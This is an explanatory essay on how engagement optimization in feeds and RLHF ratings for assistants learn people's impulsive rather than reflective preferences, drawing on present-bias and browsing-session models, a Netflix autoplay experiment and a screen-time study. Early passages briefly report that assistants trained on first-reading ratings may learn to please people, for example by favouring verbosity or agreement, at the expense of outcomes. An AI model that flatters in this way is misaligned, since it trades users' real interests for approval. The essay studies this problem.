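# How engagement metrics and in-the-moment ratings teach AI systems people's impatient preferences

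## What does it mean for a system to learn the impatient self's preferences?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a person sees next, learn mostly from records of engagement, such as clicks, watch time, session length and return visits. AI assistants learn partly from ratings that people give during a conversation or just after it. In both cases, training treats what a person does or says in the moment as evidence of what that person wants. But people often have different preferences when they decide ahead of time or look back, called their reflective preferences. A system that learns only from in-the-moment behavior and ratings may show people more of the things they would, on reflection, want less of.

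*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party. A guest standing next to a bowl of crisps eats nearly all of them without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that bowl too and goes home feeling slightly ill. The host meant well, but was wrong to infer that the guest wanted the crisps from the fact that the guest ate them. How reliable that inference is depends on the food, and a host who keeps refilling the salad will rarely go wrong.

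Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform choosing what to put in a feed can make the host's mistake. Even if it ignored advertising revenue and aimed only at its users' welfare, it could make them worse off because it infers what they want from what they do, as the host did from the bowl. They use a formal model of browsing sessions to work out when this happens. Similarly, an assistant trained on answers that people liked on first reading may learn to please them at the expense of how things turn out. Momentary signals can still be useful in both cases. Clickbait gets many views, but in a conference poster Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most-viewed video might simply be the best one.

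### From behaviour to a training target

The host relied on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Economists have used versions of it since Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, if a person chooses X from a set that also contains Y, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. Choices must be consistent to form a preference, so someone who takes X when Y is available should not take Y and leave X on another occasion. A person who decides on Monday not to watch clips on Tuesday night, and then watches them, breaks that rule, unless we count the time of choosing as part of the option.

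Feeds apply the assumption through engagement optimization: predict what the user will do with each item, then rank the items by the prediction. The social network X released the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the notes that X (2026) supplies with the code describe the steps. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads the user's history and estimates for each post the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking, replying, clicking and dwelling (lingering on the post). The score of a post is then

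$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that X gives to action $i$. High-scoring posts go to the top, the user reacts, and the reactions join the history that feeds the next round of predictions. Twitter, as X used to be called, had earlier published a formula of the same shape, which according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* was the first that any major platform had made public.

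Some of the weights are negative, so a post ranks lower if the model predicts that a user will respond by blocking, muting or reporting. This demotes posts that people dislike on sight, but not posts that they enjoy at midnight and regret the next morning, because they have no reason to report a post while they are enjoying it.

Assistants come to depend on momentary feedback by a different route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form, a language model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such comparisons developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, is the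 Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two answers have equal reward $r$, the model predicts even odds. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure finds the rewards that best reproduce people's choices. It doesn't use the reasons for those choices, so an answer that people chose for a bad reason still gets a high reward.

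A reward model can also copy its raters badly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as verbosity and found that they correlated at +0.36 with trained reward models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. This is a separate problem from impatient preferences, which would remain even if a reward model copied its raters perfectly, because they result from when raters give feedback. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that people often give this feedback before they have acted on an answer, checked its claims or experienced its consequences.

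### Present bias

Why would someone's choice in the moment differ from their own plan? The usual answer in economics is present bias: people give extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so that a plan made earlier is reversed when the moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, ask the reader to imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February virtually everyone would take the seven hours. On the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off. (This is an appeal to common experience, not an experiment.)

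The standard formula has two parameters, beta and delta. A person at time $t$ values the future as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \delta^3 u_{t+3} + \dots\right), \qquad 0 < \beta, \delta \le 1,$$

where $u_t$ is how good or bad things are at time $t$. Delta is ordinary discounting, which shrinks the future by the same proportion with every step. Beta is a single extra markdown on everything that isn't happening right now. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took the formula from a model of altruism between generations and used it for conflict within one person. When beta equals 1 the extra markdown disappears, and a person's ranking of two dates stays the same however close they get. When beta is below 1 it can flip. Take beta as 0.7, delta as 1, and let each hour of work count as one unit of discomfort. In February the two jobs weigh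 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the April 1 job is the lighter one. On 1 April its seven hours count in full, the later eight still count as 5.6, and the person postpones.

Suppose a session of watching short clips gives a user pleasure worth 6 tonight and tiredness worth −8 tomorrow. With the same beta and delta, the session is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4 to her this evening, so she watches. If someone had asked her the day before, she would have said no, because both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future and she would have discounted both: 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4.

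What the platform has is a record that she watched. Here she is beside two other users who leave exactly the same record:

| User | Tiredness tomorrow | Worth in the moment | Worth the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 8 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 | 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4 |
| Unbiased, tires less (β = 1, δ = 1) | 5.6 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 |
| Steadily impatient (β = 1, δ = 0.7) | 8 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 | 0.7 × 6 − 0.49 × 8 = 0.28 |

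Late nights do the unbiased user little harm, so she benefits when a platform shows her more clips. The steadily impatient user cares less about tomorrow, but this is equally true every day, so her choice matches her plan. Only the present-biased user ends up doing what she had decided against. In this literature, "impatient" usually means weighing the present against the future differently once the moment of choice arrives, which is narrower than caring little for the future.

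More clicks would not help the platform tell the three users apart. Even if it could vary how enjoyable the clips are and find the exact point at which each user gives up, all three would stop once the pleasure fell below 5.6. Choices in the moment reveal only how much tomorrow's tiredness counts tonight, which is the tiredness multiplied by the discount. A choice made one day ahead would separate the present-biased user from the other two, since she would then turn down any session with pleasure below 8.

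How much her present bias harms her depends on whether she foresees it. A naive person doesn't. The day before, she decides that the session isn't worth it, assumes that she will think the same tomorrow, and takes no precautions. A sophisticated person knows that tomorrow evening she will value the session at +0.4 and watch. She may therefore want a commitment device, a restriction on her own later choices such as a screen-time limit, and in this example she would accept a nuisance of up to 1.4 to have one. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that only sophisticated people have a reason to restrict themselves, so paying for a limit is good evidence of bias, but not having one is only weak evidence against it. They think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

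Foreseeing one's own impatience doesn't always help, either. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it reduces procrastination on activities with an immediate burden, such as writing a paper, but can make things worse when the reward is immediate. If a treat improves each day it is left alone, a person who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today. Because she can foresee this too, she may give in even earlier.

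Much of the literature describes this conflict as one between two selves. Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive decision-maker "system 1" and the forward-looking one "system 2", while disclaiming the names' further psychological connotations. Laibson divides the person by date, with a separate self controlling each period's choice, so no self is permanently the impatient one. Monday's self can plan soberly for Tuesday while still being biased about Monday. Both divisions are devices for modelling inconsistent choices mathematically, not findings about the brain. Clicks come from whichever self is in control at the time, so a system trained on clicks learns that self's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues go further and call system 2's preferences the person's real ones, a claim one can dispute.

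### The inversion problem

Present bias is one example of a more general difficulty, which Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) call the inversion problem. Their paper, *The Inversion Problem*, distinguishes predicting what a person will do from inversion, which means working backwards from what the person did to the mental state behind it.

Kleinberg et al. compare clicks to sonar echoes. A submarine commander wants a picture of the surrounding water but has only a series of echo times. To turn those times into distances, the commander needs to know how the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that knowledge, more echoes don't help. Kleinberg et al. argue that interpreting clicks also requires a theory, but that nobody notices it's missing because a click already seems to mean "I like this".

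They also describe an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reliably restocks staples such as milk. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and had been limiting it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones, then more of them. Its engineers would naturally judge it by the accuracy of its predictions, and by that standard it is doing very well, which makes the failure hard to see. Keeping only small bags was also part of the owner's behaviour, a homemade commitment device, and the pantry's orders undid it.

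In the clip example, the platform has solved the prediction problem once it knows that the user will watch. To solve the inversion problem, it must separate the effect of her tiredness from the effect of her beta, and it can't do that from evening clicks alone, however many it collects.

The argument applies to more than self-control. Baseball umpires call strikes in a rough oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book, so a machine trained on their calls would learn the oval. Radiologists may make as much as 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and a system trained on their diagnoses would learn from the ones they made when tired as well as the rest. As far as Kleinberg et al. knew, developers of such systems typically didn't record how long the radiologist had been working.

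One objection is that people have no underlying preferences to infer from their behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes economists who treat preferences as summaries of choice patterns and decline to discuss mental processes. For them, a platform that predicts choices correctly has found the preferences. It also describes psychologists who hold that people construct a preference when somebody asks for one. If so, the preferences people report in a calm questionnaire are also constructed, and have no special claim to be the real ones. Kleinberg et al. concede much of this, saying that nobody can hope to measure true preferences and using "true preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

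I think the weaker claim is enough for the practical point, whichever view of preference one takes. If people choose one way quickly and another way on reflection, data on their quick choices are a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection.

### Four ways a momentary signal can mislead

To infer people's reflective preferences from their behaviour, we need to explain how the two came to differ. There are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

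A person with present bias knows the later cost of a choice but gives it too little weight. The telltale sign is that she acts against her own earlier plan, and she may have paid for a commitment device to limit her later choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that researchers regard these devices as "smoking guns", because no time-consistent preference explains them. Warning the user in the example about tomorrow's tiredness would do little, because the user has already taken it into account.

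Habit, or automatic response, involves no weighing of downsides, as when someone swipes to the next clip without thinking. Kleinberg et al. treat this separately from self-control and stress that automatic responses mostly serve people well. The sign of an automatic response is that the choice changes when the person has to slow down, even though the downsides, their timing and her knowledge of them stay the same. Something like this may affect raters too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a 2026 paper, cites findings that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them. Haste could explain part of that, though the findings as cited don't establish it.

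False expectations are a separate problem. Suppose a fourth user has no present bias but expects tiredness of 5.6 and gets 8. The session looks worth 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 to her both the day before and in the moment, so her choice matches her plan and she wouldn't want a screen-time limit. She finds out the next morning that it was worth 6 − 8 = −2. Asking her in advance wouldn't help, because she would make the same mistake then. Hindsight feedback would help, which is a judgement given after the person, or an evaluator, has seen what the interaction led to.

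For assistants, this looks like the most likely of the four. When a rater compares two answers, the more obvious danger is that the better-sounding one is wrong, not that the rater is giving up tomorrow's sleep for tonight's fun. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, evaluators also often prefer a partial piece of work because they expect it to continue well, and the preference may reverse if they expect it to continue badly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues looked for revised judgments in daily life with a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Eight participants used it for two weeks and produced 182 conversations, 71 of them with a follow-up. Trust ratings changed at follow-up (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants attributed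 this more to having checked outcomes or revisited their options than to the passage of time. With only eight participants, this is weak evidence, and the researchers call the findings exploratory.

Lastly, the system can influence the signal it learns from. The clearest case is position bias in web search: people click on results near the top of the page even when better ones sit lower down. A ranking algorithm that doesn't correct for this will keep the top result on top because it was there already. Kleinberg et al. recount that researchers measured the effect with eye-tracking and engineers then built rankings that allow for it. The stronger claim that a display can change what people want in a lasting way needs separate evidence, because position bias shows only that a display can shift clicks.

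A single evening can involve all four. Autoplay starts the next clip, the viewer doesn't really decide anything, she misjudges how tired she will be, and she had meant to be asleep by eleven. The log records only that she watched. Even a record of how choices change over time may not be enough to explain the changes. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) followed people's answers to hypothetical kidney-allocation cases over several days and found that their preferences shifted. It concluded that explaining the shifts would take richer data than the choices, such as people's own descriptions of their reasons.

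## When does more engagement leave users worse off?

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of browsing sessions that shows when longer sessions mean happier users and when they mean less happy ones. It assumes that users act on impulse some of the time and think ahead the rest of the time, for whatever psychological reason, and it doesn't use the beta and delta parameters of present bias. That assumption is enough to produce long sessions that do users no good, and users who abruptly quit a service they had been using more and more.

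### How a session unfolds

The user meets items, such as posts or short videos, one at a time. Four numbers describe her situation:

- $v$, the value of an average item to her while she is still interested, as she would judge it on reflection;
- $W$, the outside option, which is what she gives up by taking one more item instead of doing something else;
- $q$, the span of the content, which is the probability after each item that she still wants more;
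- $p$, its moreishness, which is the probability that an item makes her take the next one without deliberating.

After each item, the user's impulsive system 1 reacts first. With probability $p$, she continues straight to the next item on impulse. Otherwise, her forward-looking system 2 decides whether to stay.

While she is still interested, she continues whichever system is in control. System 2 continues because the process is memoryless. Her prospects are the same as they were at the start, so if the visit was worth starting, it is worth continuing. She is certain to take one item, and takes a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on. On average, she therefore wants $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$ items, and each gives her a net value of $v - W$.

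At some point she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. She would now like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook her. She takes a first unwanted item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$, and so on, which adds up to $p/(1-p)$. Each of these costs her $W$. Putting the two phases together, her expected utility $S$ and the expected session length $T$ are

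$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the first expression is negative she doesn't visit at all, and both numbers are zero.

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the utility. Value doesn't appear in the formula for session length, so as long as people still turn up, a platform that looks only at session length can't tell whether the items are worth a little or a lot.

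### Two feeds with the same numbers

In this example, $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish. The last row shows a different change, in which $p$ stays at zero and the content holds the user's real interest for longer.

| Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
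| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the platform tests each change by showing the old feed to some users and the new one to others. Setting $p = 5/6$ or $q = 0.9$ doubles the average session from 5 items to 10. One of these changes wipes out everything the user gained from her visits and the other doubles that gain, but both tests show the same increase in session length.

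Recording every session length, and not only the average, wouldn't always show how much a feed benefits the user. The two phases follow the same kind of random process, so swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the probability of any session length. For example, sessions average 8 items both on a feed with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.75$, which gives the user a utility of 2, and on a feed with $q = 0.75$ and $p = 0.8$, which gives her a utility of 0.

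If the platform keeps raising $p$, where does it stop? Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the answer: when only moreishness can change, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. The proof is short. Suppose that at some level of $p$ she still gains from her visits. Raise $p$ by a small enough amount and she still gains a little, so she keeps coming, but her sessions are now longer. No level at which she gains can therefore be the one that maximizes engagement. At any level where she would lose, she stays away and engagement is zero. That leaves only the level at which she neither gains nor loses (the proof assumes that she still visits in that case), which is

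$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W}{\frac{v-W}{1-q} + W}.$$

With the numbers above this is $1 - 1/6 = 5/6$.

A platform that is trying to make a user happier, but treats longer sessions as success, will keep trying to lengthen them until she is about to leave. By then she has nothing to gain from using it. Economists would expect a monopolist to leave a customer in the same position, but the monopolist would keep the value she lost, whereas here nobody does.

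Once $p$ passes 5/6, she quits, and her engagement drops straight from 10 items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and observe that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among a platform's heaviest users. Across a population, engagement would fall more gradually, because people differ in what else they could be doing. A user whose outside option is worth 1.5, for example, quits once $p$ passes 0.625. The remaining users' sessions keep getting longer, so the average across active users keeps rising as others leave.

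### When moreish content is also better content

Platforms can rarely change moreishness alone, since a video that grabs people may well be more fun to watch too. The paper's third example therefore lets value rise with moreishness, $v = v_0 + kp$, where $k$ sets how fast. With $v_0 = 2$, $k = 0.8$ and the other numbers as before, utility starts at 5 when $p = 0$, peaks at 6 when $p = 0.5$, then falls back to 5 at $p = 0.75$ and to zero at about $p = 0.9$. Over the same four values of $p$, session length keeps rising, from 5 items to 6, then 8, then nearly 14.

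So a platform that starts at $p = 0$ and follows engagement does the right thing at first. It should stop at $p = 0.5$, but no change in session lengths marks that point. As before, the platform continues until the user gains nothing, and because the content is now better, she puts up with more unwanted items along the way.

Proposition 3.2 puts the best level for the user at

$$p_S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{W(1-q)}{k}}$$

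and has engagement peak where her utility is zero. As worded, it places $p_S$ strictly between 0 and 1. The paper's own proof shows that this holds only if $k$ is larger than $W(1-q)$, which is 0.2 in the example. To see why, start from $p = 0$ and raise $p$ slightly. Each of the $1/(1-q)$ wanted items becomes better by $k$ times the rise, while the user picks up unwanted items at a cost of $W$ times the rise. If $k$ is only 0.1, the gain is half the loss, and the user would be best off with no moreishness at all.

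### Content manifolds

Real platforms can control $p$, $q$ and $v$ only indirectly, by choosing features they can observe, such as topic, length or source. Each choice produces some combination of the three hidden numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues treat every combination as a point in three-dimensional space and call the set of points a platform can reach its content manifold. When a test shows that a new ranking lengthens sessions, the platform has moved to another point on the manifold without learning which of the three numbers changed. They note that a restaurant has an easier task because it knows the nutritional content of its food.

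The simplest way to change $p$, $q$ and $v$ is to mix sources. Proposition 3.3 shows that a feed which draws each item at random from several sources behaves like a single source whose $p$, $q$ and $v$ are the weighted averages of theirs. For example, tutorials might have $p = 0$ and celebrity gossip $p = 0.9$, both with $q = 0.8$ and $v = 2$. Gossip alone would give the user $5 - 9 = -4$, so she would stay away. In an even mix, $p$ averages 0.45, and she consumes less than one unwanted item per session and still gains about 4.2. A little gossip does little harm because the number of unwanted items grows slowly at first and then very fast as the share of gossip rises. But a platform maximizing engagement would raise that share to about 93 per cent, where $p$ reaches 5/6.

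The paper's Theorem 4.1 gives general reasons why the most engaging point on a manifold might differ from the best one for the user. The most engaging content must be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. If it isn't more moreish, its extra length can't consist of unwanted items, so the user must stay interested for longer. She then takes more items that she wants and no more that she doesn't, yet she is worse off, so each wanted item must be worth less to her.

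That second possibility involves no lapse of self-control. Someone watches videos to learn how to fix a tap. A good video has a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, so she watches two on average and gains 4. A padded series has a value of 1.2 and a span of 0.9, so she watches ten and gains 2. She deliberately chose to watch each of the ten because she still hadn't learned how to fix the tap. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives a comparable case with a chatbot that charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer who wants a quick answer is better off with a short one.

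### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

The same framework applies to interface features such as autoplay, which raises $p$ by removing a moment when the user might have stopped to think. How much this matters depends on how high $p$ already is for the content, so autoplay can't be judged without considering what it plays. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 adds about a tenth of an unwanted item to each session, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five.

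*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* reports a 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix viewers in the United States to keep autoplay or turn it off for 10 to 17 days, and compared their viewing records with the preceding six months. Sessions had averaged about 56 minutes before the study, and turning autoplay off shortened them by 17.6 minutes. Daily viewing was 21 minutes lower than it would otherwise have been, but both groups watched more than before the study, and the group without autoplay increased less. The result for sessions is clearer, because they stayed about the same length in the group that kept autoplay and became shorter in the other.

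The model predicts shorter sessions without autoplay, but shorter sessions don't show that viewers were better off. Without autoplay, people had to press a button, and the gap between episodes grew by about 24 seconds. Some may have stopped because pressing it was a nuisance, including some who would have enjoyed another episode. In the model, a pause doesn't make an interested user worse off. The model also implies that if autoplay had been making visits less worthwhile, and viewers knew it, they should have come back more often once it was off. The experiment found no clear change in the time between sessions, though two weeks is a short time to detect one.

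Reminders to take a break can reduce engagement and leave the user better off. Kleinberg and colleagues model a reminder as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, since it doesn't satisfy anyone's appetite for videos. Suppose every tenth item is a reminder with $p = 0$, $v = 0$ and $q = 1$. On the feed with $p = 0.8$, the averages become $p = 0.72$, $q = 0.82$ and $v = 1.8$. The user's utility rises from 1 to about 1.9, and her session shrinks from 9 items to about 8. On the feed with $p = 0$, the same reminders lower her utility from 5 to about 4.4 because they only interrupt her.

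Other services let people pick the next item from a menu. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt it. In the paper's extended model, the user scans the options in random order and takes the first that appeals to system 1. If none does, system 2 picks the best option or leaves. If each option has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to system 1, then system 1 makes the choice 41 per cent of the time with five options and 88 per cent of the time with twenty. A longer menu therefore gives system 2 more options but makes it less likely that system 2 will do the choosing.

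In the paper's simulations, engagement usually peaks at a longer menu than the one that is best for the user, but it can also peak at a shorter one. In one constructed example, going from one option to two raises the user's utility from 0.020 to 0.022 and cuts her average consumption from 1.01 items to 0.77. With two options she can be pickier, and she leaves if neither is good. The gain is tiny, but it shows that maximising engagement does not always lead to offering too many choices.

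The model is less reassuring about videos embedded in other sites and messages, because people come across them without having decided to visit the platform. System 2 has the most control over that decision.

### Users who misjudge the visit

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user correctly predicts how good a visit will be on average, including the part she will regret. She doesn't have to know $p$, $q$ and $v$ separately. This assumption matters a lot because only the prospect of her leaving limits how moreish the feed becomes.

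That limit disappears if the user is naive. She knows she will enjoy about five items and assumes she will stop when she has had enough, so she values every visit at 5, whatever $p$ is, and always comes. The paper doesn't work through this case, but its formulas still describe what happens once she has started. At $p = 0.9$ she takes 14 items, 5 she wants and 9 she doesn't, and ends with a utility of $5 - 9 = -4$. At $p = 0.95$ she takes 24 items and ends with $-14$. Engagement now keeps rising with $p$ instead of peaking, and no one goes cold turkey. An engagement-maximizing platform can therefore make her visits harmful while its figures keep improving, whereas in the paper's version it can at worst make them worthless.

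She doesn't have to be completely naive. A user who takes $p$ to be 0.8 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 1 but loses 4. Repeated disappointment should correct her estimate if she notices it and blames the visit. Before the Netflix experiment started, 95 per cent of participants agreed that they felt in control of how long they spent on the service. Yet turning off autoplay, which is on by default, shortened sessions by almost a third. Participants may have underestimated autoplay's effect, or they may have known that it kept them watching for longer and not minded, which would also count as being in control. However, 62 per cent disagreed with a statement about liking content to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on, which suggests that some did mind.

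Users might also look further ahead than the model allows. Its users decide only whether to visit and when to stop, but real people sometimes skip a video so that the service will show them fewer like it. In Shirali's model of such users, system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, system 1 decides how long the user then stays, and the algorithm learns the user's type from what she accepts. For example, someone who wants calm music while working may also be a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she stays for ten tracks of the singer but only four of calm music, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will recommend the singer unless she accepts the singer's songs less than 40 per cent of the time.

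A user who refuses a recommendation gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that steering the algorithm this way benefits her only if she plans far enough ahead, and that she may need to plan a long way ahead. Users who don't plan far enough ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective. Even a signal that takes slightly more effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can considerably reduce how far ahead users need to plan. These results assume an idealized algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves, and they don't show how many people steer successfully in practice.

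### Independent items and other simplifications

The model also treats the items as independent draws from the same pool. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that a session, even one that is too long for the user, uses up only a small part of a large platform's content. The assumption seems reasonable for a feed of unrelated clips, but it fits Netflix badly, because series made up about 86 per cent of the participants' viewing time and each episode leads into the next. In a series, moreishness would probably be higher after a cliffhanger and lower after a finale. The model also leaves out habit. It keeps $p$ fixed however much the user has watched in earlier weeks, whereas in models of addiction, past consumption can change how much a person wants or enjoys the next dose.

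The main model's assumption that the user loses interest all at once matters less than it might seem. The paper also analyses a version in which interest fades, with each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. A user with foresight then responds to moreish content by leaving at an earlier opportunity, because she knows she may not get another one soon. Suppose the first item is worth 3, each later one is worth a fifth less than the last, and $W$ is 1. Sessions grow to about 6.1 items as $p$ rises to 0.53, then drop to about 5.2 at $p = 0.54$, because she starts trying to leave one item sooner. Engagement therefore goes up and down in a sawtooth as $p$ rises, while her utility declines smoothly, so even a fall in session length needn't mean the content has improved.

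Engagement is an unreliable guide to what people want even in a model without a two-system switch. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models users who weigh how much an item would enrich them against how tempting it is, and who may pick a tempting item that does them less good. Temptation affects which item they choose, while moreishness affects whether they go on to another.

### When the platform is paid for attention

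Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform means well. Someone who built a browser plug-in to re-rank a user's feed purely for her benefit would misread her in the same way if the plug-in could use only her activity. In their model, a company that earns a fixed amount for every item viewed would choose the same feed as a benevolent platform that relies on session length. If both learned of the mistake, only the benevolent platform would want to correct it.

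A profit motive also attracts competitors. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competing platforms that are free to use and earn more the more attention they get. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive service is worse for a consumer to join, but once she has joined several, she gives more of her attention to the more addictive ones.

Competition has two opposing effects on how addictive platforms are. People who can turn to other services lose little by refusing a bad one, which pushes platforms to become less addictive. But platforms can also take attention from one another by becoming more addictive. This second effect tends to be stronger when attention is scarce, because people have no spare time and a platform can gain minutes only by taking them from rivals. More competition then makes services worse. When attention is plentiful, a lone platform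 can be highly addictive without driving people away, and competition makes services better.

For the same reason, a cap on the time people may spend can help them by reducing what a platform gains from being addictive. In this model, charging a price that doesn't depend on use removes that incentive entirely, and addictiveness falls to zero. Consumers can still be better off with services that make money from their attention. Because the other platforms offer so much for an extra hour, users can more easily leave any one of them, and each may have to treat its users better to keep them. Actual subscription businesses are also less simple than the model. Netflix charges subscribers a fee and still turns autoplay on by default, possibly because it expects people who watch more to cancel less.

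A rival's behaviour can also have odd effects. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a hypothetical competitor of Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content, which lengthens sessions but makes people less likely to start new ones. Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, although the competitor has become worse at attracting users. It may even give up so much profit this way that people use Instagram more than before.

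### When engagement is still a good guide

None of this makes engagement useless. Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximizing it does almost as well as maximizing utility: no available content is very moreish, and all of it is of roughly equal value. More exactly, suppose that $p$ never exceeds $m$ and that $v$ always lies within $\varepsilon$ of some typical value $v_0$. Then the user's loss from getting the most engaging feed instead of the best one is at most

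$$2\varepsilon\, E[T_{\text{best}}] + \frac{m(v_0 + \varepsilon)}{1-m},$$

where $T_{\text{best}}$ is the session length on the best feed. If $m$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, $v_0$ is 2 and the best feed holds her for 5 items, she loses at most about 0.6 out of a utility of roughly 5. If $m$ is 0.8, the limit is above 8, more than she had to lose, and the theorem offers no protection.

Both conditions are necessary for the guarantee, because low moreishness rules out the gossip and similar values rule out the padded tutorials. A library of calculus lectures of similar quality might meet both conditions, but a general-purpose video feed probably wouldn't. A platform can't check either condition from session lengths, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also using surveys and other outside data.

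The kind of engagement a platform counts also matters. Long sessions can come from impulse, but in the model people return only if they expect a visit to be worth it, so return visits give some information about what they want on reflection. Platforms already optimize for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that scores recommendations partly by what follows them, including deeper sessions and the user taking up new interests. In live tests it improved measures of both engagement and retention. How much users benefit when retention improves depends on how well they predict what a visit will be worth. If they predict correctly, they will leave a feed that wastes their time. But the naive user at $p = 0.9$ comes back the next evening, expecting to gain 5.

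## Do people use social media more than they want, and would they pay for limits?

The limits people set today on tomorrow's screen time can show whether they use an app more than they would have chosen to in advance, which clicks alone can't show. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered more than a thousand Americans a tool for setting such limits in 2020. Most people set limits and kept them, their social media use fell by about a sixth, and many would have turned down money to keep the tool. The researchers combined these results with a model of habit to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

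"Addiction" has a narrower meaning in their title than in medicine. It combines habit formation, in which using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, with self-control problems, in which people use something more than they would have chosen beforehand. The experiment measured each with a separate treatment.

### The payments and the limits

Allcott and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal what the study was about. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app written for the study that recorded which app was on their screen. The study ran from March to July 2020 and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final analysis spent 153 minutes a day on these six apps, out of 333 minutes on their phones. About 42 per cent thought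 they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else thought they used them too much, and wanted to cut back by 34 per cent on average.

A random quarter of participants learned that, three weeks later, they could earn money by using the six apps less. They would get $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 for each hour avoided, up to $150. During those 20 days they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer, or 39 per cent less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, about an eighth of what people had used at the start. In the three weeks after that, they used them 12 minutes a day less, or about 8 per cent of starting use.

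How much people use social media today therefore affects how much they use it later, though the experiment doesn't show why. People may have stopped reaching for their phones automatically, found other things to do, or lost touch with friends online.

Someone who knows that social media is habit-forming has a reason to cut back before the payments start, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. Participants did know this, since they correctly predicted that the effect of the payments would last. But in the three weeks before the payments they used the apps only 5 minutes a day less, and most of that reduction came early, when it would have helped least. Excluding the early part, Allcott and colleagues estimated the response at 12 per cent of what a fully forward-looking person would have done, so participants mostly did not act on what they knew about the habit.

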